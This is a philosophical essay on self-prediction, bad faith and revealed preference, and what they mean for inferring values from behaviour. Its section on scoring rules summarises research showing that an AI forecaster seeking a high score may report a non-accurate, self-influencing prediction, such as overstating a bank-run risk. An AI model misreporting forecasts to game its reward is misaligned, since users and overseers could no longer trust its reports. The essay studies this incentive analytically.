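Expecting to fail at something weakens an ordinary reason to attempt it. If a friend invites you to her wedding and you are too afraid of flying to get on the plane, accepting is unlikely to achieve anything and will waste a place at the table, so you may reasonably decline. But suppose you have already promised to go, and then receive an equally attractive invitation for the same weekend that involves no flight. You can't justify accepting it by saying that you would probably have broken your promise anyway. On this account, Pierre treats his friend's trust as if it were only a good result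 that he is unlikely to achieve.

Schwenkler and Bierson have a good counterexample to White's rule. Leanne is also bad at keeping secrets, and a friend tells her a funny, harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. She would rather have the $20 than a laugh, but she thinks she is very likely to let the secret out, so she tells it when it will get a good laugh. There seems to be nothing wrong with that, yet White's rule forbids it, because the laugh is also a reason to tell the secret rather than keep it. Schwenkler and Bierson can say that Leanne has only money at stake, whereas Pierre is betraying someone.

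They also argue that Marušić's view is unfair because it has people leave out their own weaknesses while counting other people's. If you were advising a fire brigade on whom to hire, you would take a candidate's cowardice into account. If you were the candidate, it would be strange, and possibly dangerous, to leave out your own. On their account, people should consider their own weakness of will just as they would anyone else's, and logoi exclude certain reasons regardless of whose weakness is in question.

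In one of Schwenkler and Bierson's cases, a gambler has promised to attend a close friend's anniversary party, and then learns that it will be at a casino in Las Vegas, where he might relapse into an addiction that could ruin his family. Schwenkler and Bierson think the risk of relapse could justify him in breaking the promise, but a more amusing party elsewhere would not.

The account is less convincing about rules that people make for themselves. A smoker who resolved last year to quit is about to meet an old friend who smokes terrible cigarettes. Should he bring a packet of good ones, in case he gives in? Schwenkler and Bierson say no if he quit by giving himself a rule, but think bringing them is much more reasonable if he quit by weighing the pleasure of each cigarette against its drawbacks. Whether he should bring them then depends on how he happens to think about quitting, and the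 rule binds him only while he remains committed to it. They do note that most people are better off with such rules, because a smoker who weighs up every cigarette will very easily rationalise the next one.

### When the forecast is welcome

People in these examples predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. Hieronymi calls such cases unhappy, and thinks philosophers have drawn the wrong lesson from them by neglecting the happy ones. In a happy case, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment, so you are confident too. But you haven't made this momentous decision yet, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to forget her forecast. If anything, you will be more impressed by how well she knows you.

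You can be certain what you will decide about the adoption and still have to decide it. Hieronymi argues that anyone who denies this confuses being certain with being beyond one's control. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness whatever she decides, so the outcome is uncertain but beyond her control. The outcome of the adoption is certain, yet it depends on your decision. A forecast can even be among the reasons for a choice, as when a whistle-blower comes forward partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold.

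So the fault of the man with the windfall can't be that he is sure what he will do. If he had said that he knows what he is like and will end up giving the money to his children, nobody would have accused him of anything.

Hieronymi uses the term "bad faith proper" only for two pretences. One is pretending that a prediction settles the matter without any decision. The other, which she finds in Sartre's gambler, is pretending that a decision, like a prediction, can stand without the person continuing to uphold it. Pierre makes neither pretence. He knows that he is deciding to betray his friend, and he does it for a bad reason. Hieronymi thinks he should plan his second-best course by the values he would act on if he could rely on himself. Someone who foresees a temptation and then gives in to it may simply be weak-willed, which she thinks is "no more puzzling for having been entirely predictable".

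This narrower use of the term seems an improvement, because it reserves the charge of self-deception for people who are deceiving themselves. It also makes the charge harder to prove, because the man with the windfall could use the same words whether he is pretending that the decision is not up to him or knows that it is and has lost hope of deciding well.

### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known case of this sort in 1986. In their example, someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody else would write the review as well, and he has time to do it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write it. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the review would come very late or not at all, which is the worst outcome. Philosophers known as possibilists think he should accept because he could write the review on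 time, while actualists think he should decline because he wouldn't.

Marušić would have Procrastinate treat his past delays as evidence of how difficult it will be to finish on time. Given the trouble a late review would cause other people, it may be wrong for him to accept unless he does something to make his promise credible, perhaps by asking a colleague to check on him every Friday. He should not decline merely because he predicts that he will fail. Hieronymi objects that difficulty may not be the problem. The review might be quite easy to write if Procrastinate could count on himself to sit down and write it.

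She thinks it would be irresponsible for him to accept and merely redouble his resolve. He could make a side bet to raise the stakes for himself. Otherwise, he should decline. Declining is not bad faith, because he is working around a bad decision he expects to make. But having to plan around his own future decisions is still a defect in him.

Stephen White doesn't discuss Procrastinate, but his rule clearly applies to the case. Under it, Procrastinate may decline so that somebody else can give the book a competent review on time. That reason favours declining over accepting and failing, but not over accepting and succeeding. He may not decline in order to have a summer free of the review. He would have had to give up that summer if he were more reliable, and his unreliability doesn't entitle him to it.

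Schwenkler and Bierson first ask whether Procrastinate is under an obligation. If he isn't, he may decline because he probably wouldn't finish. Presumably they would also let him count the free summer as a reason. White's rule would stop a parent from counting a child's piano recital as a reason to turn down a charity marathon that the parent probably wouldn't complete, and they find that incredible. But if Procrastinate has already accepted, he can't drop the review for a more interesting project that he is more likely to finish. In an earlier version of the case, by the philosopher Holly Smith, the professor is asked to comment on a paper by a graduate student in the same department. Schwenkler and Bierson think that the job might then oblige the professor to say yes and immediately arrange whatever would ensure that the comments get written, and that a professor whom no arrangement could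 help should resign.

In the original case, everyone except Marušić thinks Procrastinate may decline because he predicts that he won't write the review. Schwenkler and Bierson would probably also count the free summer as a reason, while White would not, and Hieronymi would probably agree with White. They disagree about which reasons a prediction can make relevant, but none of them thinks that his being likely to put off the review is a reason to put it off.

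### "That's not who I am"

The people in bad faith discussed so far have been too ready to accept what their past conduct suggests about them, but a person can also be too quick to disown it. In *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, Justin White describes a father who has promised to attend a family event and then agrees to work late the same night. White gives several versions of the story. In one, the father has no idea how far work dominates his life. In another, he knows, wishes it were otherwise, and has resigned himself to being someone who works too much. In a third, he is trying to change but slips. In a fourth, he half knows that he is a workaholic and irritably denies it whenever his family say so.

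The father stays at the office in every version, so an observer who saw only that evening would draw the same conclusion about his values each time. Asking him would not help much, because he could say "That's not who I am" whether he has never noticed, is trying to change, or is in denial. The father who is trying to change commits himself to something by saying it, while the one in denial says it to avoid having to change.

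Justin White thinks that resignation and denial are both bad faith. The resigned father refuses to see that he has some power over how he lives, and the father in denial refuses to see that his habits are his own. Wrathall and von Knobelsdorff describe a similar case. Brown does the hiring at her company and sincerely regards herself as a champion of diversity, but whenever there is a vacancy, she finds reasons why the white candidate is better qualified, even when an equally good or better minority candidate has applied.

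This matters for the objection to value learning, which relies on people not recognising inferred values as their own. If Brown saw a report that inferred her values from ten years of hiring, she would probably call them alien, but that should not count for much. The father who is trying to change has a better claim, because he admits that the pull of the office is part of him and he is working against it. Even he can't remove that pull by announcing that he has changed. If he is still at the office every evening a year from now, his family may reasonably start to doubt him, though people who sincerely want to change often relapse.

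### What the man may do with his forecast

People sometimes seem to do a thing precisely because they predict that they will do it. Hieronymi mentions a player who throws a match because she expects to lose it anyway and would like to save her strength. The Pierre who tells the secret early to spare his friend a worse betrayal is rather similar. But in neither case is the forecast alone a reason to act. The player expects that she has no realistic prospect of winning, and Pierre expects that he won't stay silent. These forecasts give them reasons to act only because the player has a use for the strength she saves and Pierre wants to hurt his friend less.

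The man's record at the track is therefore an excellent reason to have his windfall paid straight to the builder, or to put it in an account that he can't touch for a year. If a budgeting program inferred from his bank statements that he values gambling more than his house, he could likewise treat the report as a warning that he may gamble on Saturday, but it would give him no reason to place the bet.

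## An agent that does whatever it predicts it will do

The gambler's forecast did not stop him from keeping his money. Suppose instead that an agent's only rule for choosing is to do whatever it predicts it will do. Its predictions always come true, so nobody can accuse it of misreading the evidence. It can still choose very badly, and a small model shows why.

### Two accurate predictions

The agent has to do either A or B. Let p be its credence (its degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that it will do A, and let f(p) be the chance that it does A given that credence. The prediction is accurate when f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

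When someone forecasts a sunrise, f is flat, because the sun comes up whatever anyone believes. This agent's behaviour depends on its credence, since it does whichever of A and B it thinks likelier. So f(p) is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. If the agent is certain that it will do A, it does A, and it was right. If it is certain that it will do B, it does B, and it was right again. Both p = 1 and p = 0 are accurate. (If the agent tosses a coin at exactly one half, that is accurate too, but the slightest change in confidence will tip it to one side.)

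Suppose A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 2. These values don't affect what it does, because neither appears in f. An agent at p = 0 predicts itself perfectly and always chooses B, giving up 8 units of value each time. Anyone who inferred its values from its behaviour would conclude that it prefers B.

If the agent starts at p = 0.3, B seems more likely, so it will do B. Once it takes this into account, it lowers p to 0. Since f(0) = 0, the prediction then stays the same and the agent settles on B. If it had started at 0.7, it would have settled on A. The outcome is the same whether the 0.3 came from a long record of doing B or from a typing error.

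An agent that picked the more valuable option would have f(p) = 1 for every p. The only accurate prediction would then be p = 1, and the agent could find it by first working out what to do.

People can be in a position similar to the first agent's. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova considers a woman deciding whether to pursue a career in philosophy, where women hold an estimated 16.6% of full-time jobs. If she treats the statistics as settling whether she will stay, she may well bring about her own failure. Vavova, like Marušić, thinks she should use them to plan instead.

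An agent that does the opposite of what it is told it will do is harder to predict. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes such an agent, Bob. If someone tells Bob he will do A, he does B, and vice versa, so neither definite prediction can be accurate once he hears it.

### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Perhaps the agent would do better if someone paid it for good forecasts. A scoring rule awards points according to the forecast and what then happens. The quadratic rule, for instance, awards 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect the most points for reporting exactly what they believe, and fewer for any other report. (The logarithmic rule, another of this kind, is also the usual training objective for language models, with the sign reversed.)

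This works if the forecast has no effect on the event, as most writers on scoring rules assume. It doesn't help our agent, which earns the full point whether it forecasts p = 0 or p = 1.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when forecasts do have an effect. In their main example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

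$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster can expect 0.76 points at 60% and 0.91 at either 10% or 90%. The rule favours the more extreme forecasts, but it is indifferent between a probable run and a probable escape.

An earlier essay by the same group, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, proves that any symmetric strictly proper scoring rule favours more extreme fixed points. It also shows that an asymmetric one can be built to favour any chosen outcome. So a designer could get our agent to do A by making accurate forecasts of A worth more points. But the designer would then have put the preference for A into the rule, and A's value of 10 would still not be the reason the agent chose it.

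A forecaster who only wants a high score may not report a fixed point. In the bank example, forecasting a run with certainty raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and the expected score to 0.946, which is higher than the expected score of any accurate forecast. The forecaster loses a little by overstating the danger but gains more by making the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, and leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

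If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a proper scoring rule can make the best report as accurate as anyone wants. But the rewards become extremely uneven. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best report is this accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that the classical rules fail to elicit correct forecasts even if forecasters make them conditional on whatever carries the forecast's influence to the outcome.

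Oesterheld and colleagues find a way to get honest forecasts. The forecaster treats the current chance of the event as given, reports it, sees how the report changes the chance, and repeats. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 30% moves to 24.6% and then towards 10%, while one who starts at 70% climbs towards 90%. They think this could be safer in an AI system built only to make predictions, because the system wouldn't be choosing the outcome to serve any goal. But our agent got from 0.3 to B by the same procedure, and an agent making a decision needs to choose the outcome for a reason.

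### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Isaac Levi would object to the model much earlier, because he thinks an agent deciding between A and B shouldn't have a credence p at all. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that people making a choice must regard each of their options as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that they should not assign any probability to their options, not even 0.5. Levi doesn't object to their predicting choices they will make later, or to other people predicting what they will do now.

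His main argument is about betting. Many decision theorists measure credence by the bets a person would accept. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Suppose a woman is choosing between A, worth 10 units to her, and B, worth 2. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 1 unit if she chooses A. If the ticket costs c, her options are worth the following.

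| | She does A | She does B |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket | 11 − c | 2 − c |
| She doesn't buy it | 10 | 2 |

As long as c is no more than 1, she can't do better than to buy the ticket and do A. So she should be willing to pay the full 1 unit for it. If her credence is the price she would pay, she is already certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer one of her options. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some of a person's options, but here there is nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have the credence.

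Rabinowicz replies in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that Levi has shown only that she would buy the ticket together with doing A. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but it doesn't follow that he is happy to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Likewise, if she has any doubt that she will do A, she won't pay 1 unit for a ticket that pays at most 1 unit. Levi answers that buying the ticket and doing A is, by hypothesis, a single option that she can choose. If she has to consider the ticket on its own, she is no longer deciding between A and B, and Levi accepts that she can then make predictions.

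Rabinowicz eventually grants that people have no ordinary betting rates for the options they are choosing between. He concludes that credences and betting rates can diverge, because offering someone a bet can change how likely they are to do the thing. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, and he imagines himself pounding the pillow at five in the morning. Yet he clearly had a credence about sleeping before he heard of the bet.

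Hájek also argues that you can be certain you will choose rationally without being certain what you will choose, because you may still need to deliberate to work out which option is rational. He agrees with Hieronymi that being certain what you will choose doesn't put the choice beyond your control.

These replies seem to defeat the betting argument. Levi admits that people could have credences about their present choices without contradicting themselves, but he falls back on the claim, which Spohn shares, that such credences are useless for deliberation. Rabinowicz answers that they may help people deliberate efficiently, since it makes sense to spend less time on an unattractive option that you are unlikely to choose.

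The decision theorist James M. Joyce gives these credences a larger role. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his view that reasoning of the form "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. He thinks we can prevent the fallacy without abolishing the credence, by keeping the probability of doing A out of the calculation of how good A would be. As the agent deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on A rises or falls with how desirable A looks to her, and once she is certain, she has decided.

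Hájek describes a model of this kind by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An agent calculates what its current indecision is worth and raises its credence in any option worth more. If it starts at p = 0.3, indecision is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. A is worth 10, so p rises until the agent is almost certain that it will do A. Our first agent also started at 0.3 and ended with an accurate prediction, but it did B. It ignored what the options were worth and revised its prediction only to make it accurate.

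Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Levi's side reserves "belief" for states based on evidence, so a person forms an intention first and then believes that she will carry it out. Joyce counts the intention as a belief while it is still forming. Both sides accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, the principle that people who are deliberating may set aside their evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price are probably right about Joyce and Levi, but our agent violates the principle under either use of "belief", because when it has a record of doing B, it consults only that record.

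### Intentions that make themselves true

Joyce takes much of this from the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks that an intention is a kind of prediction. On his view, when you intend to get up at six, you believe that you will, this belief helps make it true, and you formed the belief because it would have that effect.

The last condition is needed because a self-fulfilling belief isn't always an intention. An insomniac who believes she won't sleep may lie awake worrying about it, which makes her belief true. But she doesn't intend to stay awake, because she didn't adopt the belief in order to keep herself awake.

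Velleman holds that people have "epistemic freedom" about their own decisions. Ordinarily, it is irrational to believe something before you have evidence for it. But if believing you will do A would lead you to do A, and believing you won't would lead you not to, you will have good evidence for either belief as soon as you adopt it. Liu and Price quote Joyce's summary that such a person may believe either one, whatever other evidence she has. This is the situation at p = 0 and p = 1, and Velleman needs something other than evidence to choose between them.

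J. David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) argues that people desire self-understanding. They want to know what they are doing and why, so they tend to do what would make sense to them given their motives, their circumstances and what they are like. Someone who knows she is hungry and has bread in the house can easily understand why she would make a sandwich, but not why she would iron the bread.

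This is a better standard than accuracy, because what the agent wants is part of what makes an action intelligible. If our agent knows that A is worth 10 to it and B only 2, doing A makes more sense. But doing what one has always done also makes sense. The man with the windfall would easily understand spending another Saturday at the track. He could also understand mending his roof, since he worries about the rain coming in, but he is less used to seeing himself as someone who mends roofs. So if people learn what they are like mainly from their own past, wanting to make sense of themselves could keep them in habits they would like to lose.

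Velleman could reply that the man has misunderstood himself if he leaves out his worry about the roof. That is fair, but the worry matters to the decision because a leaking roof is bad for the house. Joyce's version deals with this more directly, because the agent's confidence that it will take an option follows how desirable that option looks, so the agent doesn't have to choose based on intelligibility.

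### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of perception and action, represents an agent's preferences as predictions. For example, a person's preference for a body temperature of about 37 degrees becomes a high prior probability of observing that temperature, and the person puts on a coat to make the prediction come true.

To choose between plans, an agent of this kind works out a quantity called the expected free energy of each plan and favours plans for which it is low. One common way of writing it is

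$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln Q(s\mid\pi)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P(o\mid C)\big]$$

Here π is a plan, s is the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly, and o is what the agent will observe. Q represents the agent's beliefs about what would happen under the plan, and 𝔼 is an average weighted by those beliefs. The first average measures how much the agent expects to learn about s from its observations, by comparing its beliefs about s after observing o with its beliefs beforehand. The second measures how well the expected observations fit the agent's preferences, C. P(o | C) is the probability of an observation under those preferences, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both averages have a minus sign, so a plan does well if it is informative or leads to preferred outcomes.

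The formula therefore contains two kinds of prediction about outcomes. Q(o | π) is an ordinary forecast, which the agent should revise if it turns out to be wrong. P(o | C) is called a probability, but it ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them, so being too cold is not a reason for the agent to raise the probability that P(o | C) assigns to being cold.

Suppose our agent already knows the results of doing A and B, so it has nothing to learn and the first average is zero. Its designer can turn the values 10 and 2 into preferences by making P(o | C) proportional to e raised to the value of the outcome. A's outcome then has a probability of about 0.9997 and B's about 0.0003. G is roughly 0.0003 for A and 8 for B, so the agent does A. The designer put the standard that selects A into C. For body temperature, natural selection presumably put it there.

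The agent could instead learn C from its own past. If it has done A on three occasions out of ten, P(o | C) is 0.3 for the outcome of A and 0.7 for the outcome of B. G is about 1.20 for A and 0.36 for B, so the agent does B, and the values 10 and 2 again play no part in the choice. Each B is added to the agent's record, so after ten more rounds it has done A on only three occasions out of twenty, and its preference for B has grown.

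Active inference models often include some randomness, so the agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose a plan with a lower G. In the standard form, the probability of a plan is proportional to e raised to −γG, where γ sets how strongly the agent favours low values of G. With γ = 1, the agent in this example does A with a probability of 0.3, which matches its record. It would match any other record too, so f(p) = p everywhere and whatever proportion the agent has followed in the past looks right. With γ = 2, the probability of A falls to about 0.16.

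Curiosity could lead the agent to do A for a while. If it expected enough information from A, more than about 0.85 units in this example, the first average would outweigh the preference for B. But once the agent knows what A is like, it has no more information to gain, and it will go back to B unless it has already done A often enough to change its record. A system that filled in C from the smoker's purchases would have the same problem.

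### Buying a home gym

It can still be useful for people to predict what they will do. Jessica Taylor, writing in 2025, gives the example of a home gym, which is a good investment for someone who will exercise regularly and a waste of money for someone who won't. Someone deciding whether to buy one therefore has reason to predict whether they will use it.

Taylor suggests it as an alternative to New Year's resolutions, which people tend to make with little idea of how busy or tired they will be in February. Before paying for the gym, they can ask whether they expect to keep exercising if they pay for it, and whether they would then like the result better than if they hadn't. If both answers are yes, the purchase is probably sensible.

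Suppose the gym costs 600 dollars and a year of regular exercise at home is worth 1,500 dollars to the buyer, who would otherwise not exercise. If she has a 70% chance of keeping it up, her expected gain from buying the gym is 0.7 × 1,500 − 600 = 450 dollars. At 30%, she should expect to lose 150 dollars, and she breaks even at 40%. These percentages are her chance of exercising if she buys the gym, which may be higher than she would guess from her past record, because she won't have to travel and may start to think of herself as someone who exercises.

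Her prediction may therefore be partly self-fulfilling, like our agent's. Perhaps she will exercise if she expects to and give up if she doesn't, so that either prediction would be accurate. But she can ask which outcome she would rather have, and check the optimistic prediction against what she knows about her evenings. Even Levi could allow this, because she is deciding today about the gym and predicting what she will decide on other days.

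Taylor warns against buying exercise equipment merely to act the part of the person one would like to be. The chance of giving up counts against buying it, and she doesn't recommend relying on the fear of wasting money as motivation. If that chance is high, a gym membership or a cheaper way to start may be better.

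## Revealed preference: shoppers, dinner guests and social-media users

An economist who saw the receipt for a 600-dollar home gym could infer that the buyer preferred it to anything else she could have had for the money. The inference would be the same whether she exercised every morning or never used the gym. Economists have made such inferences since the 1930s, and they have argued for nearly as long about what these inferences mean.

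### Two weeks at the grocer's

By 1938, most economists had given up treating utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction. But they still explained purchases by preferences that nobody could observe, and Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from prices and purchases alone, and his main assumption became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference.

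Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea. Bundle X is three packets of coffee and one of tea, and bundle Y is one of coffee and three of tea. The prices change from one week to the next.

| | Coffee | Tea | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $5 | $3 | $18 | $14 |
| Week 2 | $3 | $5 | $14 | $18 |

In week 1 she buys X although Y is four dollars cheaper, which reveals a preference for X over Y. According to the weak axiom, she will then not buy Y in week 2, when X is four dollars cheaper. More generally, if she buys X at prices p when p·Y ≤ p·X, where p·X is the cost of X at those prices, she does not buy Y at any other prices q when q·X ≤ q·Y.

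If she did buy Y in week 2, perhaps her tastes had changed, or perhaps she was never choosing the best bundle she could afford. The teaching chapter *Revealed Preference* uses the axiom to test whether consumers are trying to get the most they can from their budgets, because estimates of what they want are meaningless if they are not. If she had bought Y in week 1 and X in week 2, she would have passed. But each time the other bundle would have cost more than she spent, so we could not tell which she preferred.

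Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how the project developed. Samuelson could not recover everything that the older theory implied about demand. Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 with a stronger axiom, which also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. The programme had begun as an attempt to get rid of utility, but it gave economists a way to calculate it. They now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict unobserved ones. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning counterpart of this method.

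### Describing choices and saying what people value

An economist who reports that our shopper prefers coffee may mean only that she picks coffee in certain circumstances when tea is available. Beck points out that economists who use the word this way at work can still tell a waiter that they prefer red wine and mean what anyone else would.

In the narrow sense, the claim is safe from the objection to value learning. If the government plans a tax on tea, the shopper's record may help predict how much tea she will buy, whether she loves coffee herself or is married to someone who does. But the narrow sense can't explain much. Beck reviews a standard argument about a diner who orders the vegetarian dish. If the diner's preference is just the pattern of choices, then explaining the order by the preference amounts to explaining the order by itself. Nor does the narrow sense help a diner who can't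 decide what to eat, because "you prefer the vegetarian dish" tells them only what they usually order.

Johanna Thoma, a recent defender of the narrow sense, argues that economists can use it without taking sides in disputes about psychology, and that it applies however people reach their decisions. Beck replies that economists could have both advantages while treating preferences as mental states. They need only define a preference by its role, together with beliefs, in producing choices, and can leave others to find out what in the brain plays that role.

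Someone who uses the pattern to decide what would be good for the shopper, or what she would want done for her, is making a claim about what she values. Her employer would be making such a claim by filling the office kitchen with coffee because of her receipts. The claim could be false even if every prediction based on the receipts were correct.

### The last apple

In Amartya Sen's best-known example, a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it. She chooses nothing over the apple, but if there had been two apples, she would have chosen an apple over nothing. That violates the weak axiom, yet nobody at the table would find her behaviour strange, since she likes apples but doesn't want to be the person who takes the last one.

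We can easily write down values that produce both choices. Suppose an apple is worth 3 to her, but embarrassment or concern for the other guests subtracts 5 if she takes the last one. The last apple is then worth −2, so she leaves it. When there are two, an apple is still worth 3, so she takes one. But the same choices would fit a guest who cares nothing for manners and suspects that people have left the last apple because it is bruised. A host who wanted to send her home with some fruit would need to know which guest she was.

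An economist can restore consistency by counting "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. Beck reports a similar case from Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting, to keep calm. These choices also look consistent once the meeting is part of the description. But we could do this for any choices. If coffee on Monday and coffee on Tuesday are different options, nobody can violate the axiom, and passing the test means nothing. To know which differences should count, we need to know what the person cares about. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

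In an earlier essay, *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that a perfectly consistent choice can also mislead. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first protests, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the smaller one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got.

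Sen uses the joke to separate sympathy from commitment. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleases him, he should be content now that his friend has the large one. He is angry, so he would probably have acted from commitment, following a rule of politeness even though it left him worse off. A parent who had watched him take the small apple week after week and concluded that he likes small apples would be wrong. The value that explains his choices is about how people should treat each other.

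The philosopher Daniel Hausman would say that the boy does prefer to take the small apple. *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant, which for the boy includes manners. This seems a reasonable use of the word, but the parent still can't infer what is good for the boy from what he prefers.

### Romeo's mistake

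Hausman's own objection to revealed preference is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo finds Juliet in the tomb, thinks she is dead, and drinks poison, but she is alive and will wake up in a few minutes. Someone who looked only at what he did and what he could have done would have to say that he preferred death to a life with Juliet, when a life with her was what he wanted most.

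Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, therefore recommends that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference. A choice depends on both a person's preferences and their beliefs about the options, so any choice could come from any preference, given suitable beliefs. Beck gives another example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Someone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

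Models of consumer choice usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that people know what they are buying. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper who has drunk coffee and tea all her life, but much less plausible for someone choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

Hausman also allows that we can fairly easily infer someone's preferences from their choices if we already know their beliefs. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks this concedes too much. An investor wants high returns and believes that soybeans will pay more than a mutual fund at the same risk. She buys the fund anyway, because she clicked on the wrong line or panicked. An observer who knew her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she wants to earn less.

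Berneman rejects the reply that the purchase shows what the buyer really believed, because we could then learn her beliefs only from her choice and could never use them to interpret it. This seems right, and it also applies to the smoker, who knows what cigarettes do to him. If we insist that he must secretly think them harmless or want the cough, we are no longer using the evidence to learn about him.

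There are also preferences that no choice could reveal. The smoker would much rather his cough turned out to be a cold than something worse. He may care about this more than anything he has bought this year, but nobody can offer him the choice.

### Taking out the mistakes

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine several proposals for how economists could infer a person's preferences by removing the mistakes from their choices. They reject the idea behind these proposals.

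Two experiments they describe show what such a proposal has to account for. In the first, researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked what they would sell it for. Both groups could go home with the mug or the money, yet the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. In the second, workers picked a free snack to arrive a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to ask for something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who picked just after lunch.

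Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested a procedure for such cases in papers published in 2007 and 2009. They separate the objects a person chooses among from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may influence the choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to what the person should get. If someone picks an apple over crisps at every hour of the day, the planner may conclude that they prefer the apple. If they pick an apple over a Mars bar after lunch but the Mars bar at five o'clock, the planner draws no conclusion. The planner may then discard choices people made when they could not pay proper attention, process the information or carry out their intentions. If hunger counts as an impairment, the planner keeps only the choice made after lunch and concludes that the person prefers the apple.

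But it isn't obvious that hunger is an impairment. If the snack will arrive at five o'clock next Tuesday, when the worker will be hungry again, a worker who chooses while hungry may have a better idea of what will be welcome. In the case of the mug, neither group of students was tired, confused or short of information, so there is no reason to discard either group's choices. And a planner who treated the number of apples in the basket as an ancillary condition would fail to explain why that number affects what Sen's guest chooses. Deciding which conditions are irrelevant already requires a view of what the person values.

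Infante and colleagues think the whole approach depends on an unstated picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become choices. They ask us to imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to every published fact. They ask whether he would be equally likely to take the cake wherever it stood.

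Joe may simply want cake more when it is in front of him, and he can't work out from logic or nutritional information how much he ought to want it. If so, his choice doesn't come from a mistake in reasoning, and correcting his reasoning won't uncover a "true" preference about cake.

The same worry applies to a proposal for doctors by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier questionnaire about risky operations are slightly inconsistent. The doctor fits a model to the answers that includes two common biases, misjudging probabilities and weighing losses more heavily than gains, then sets both biases to zero and picks the treatment the corrected model ranks highest. This is about as careful as an inference from choices can be, but the patient might still wake up and say that she does mind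 losing what she has more than she would enjoy gaining something new, and that she never thought of this as an error.

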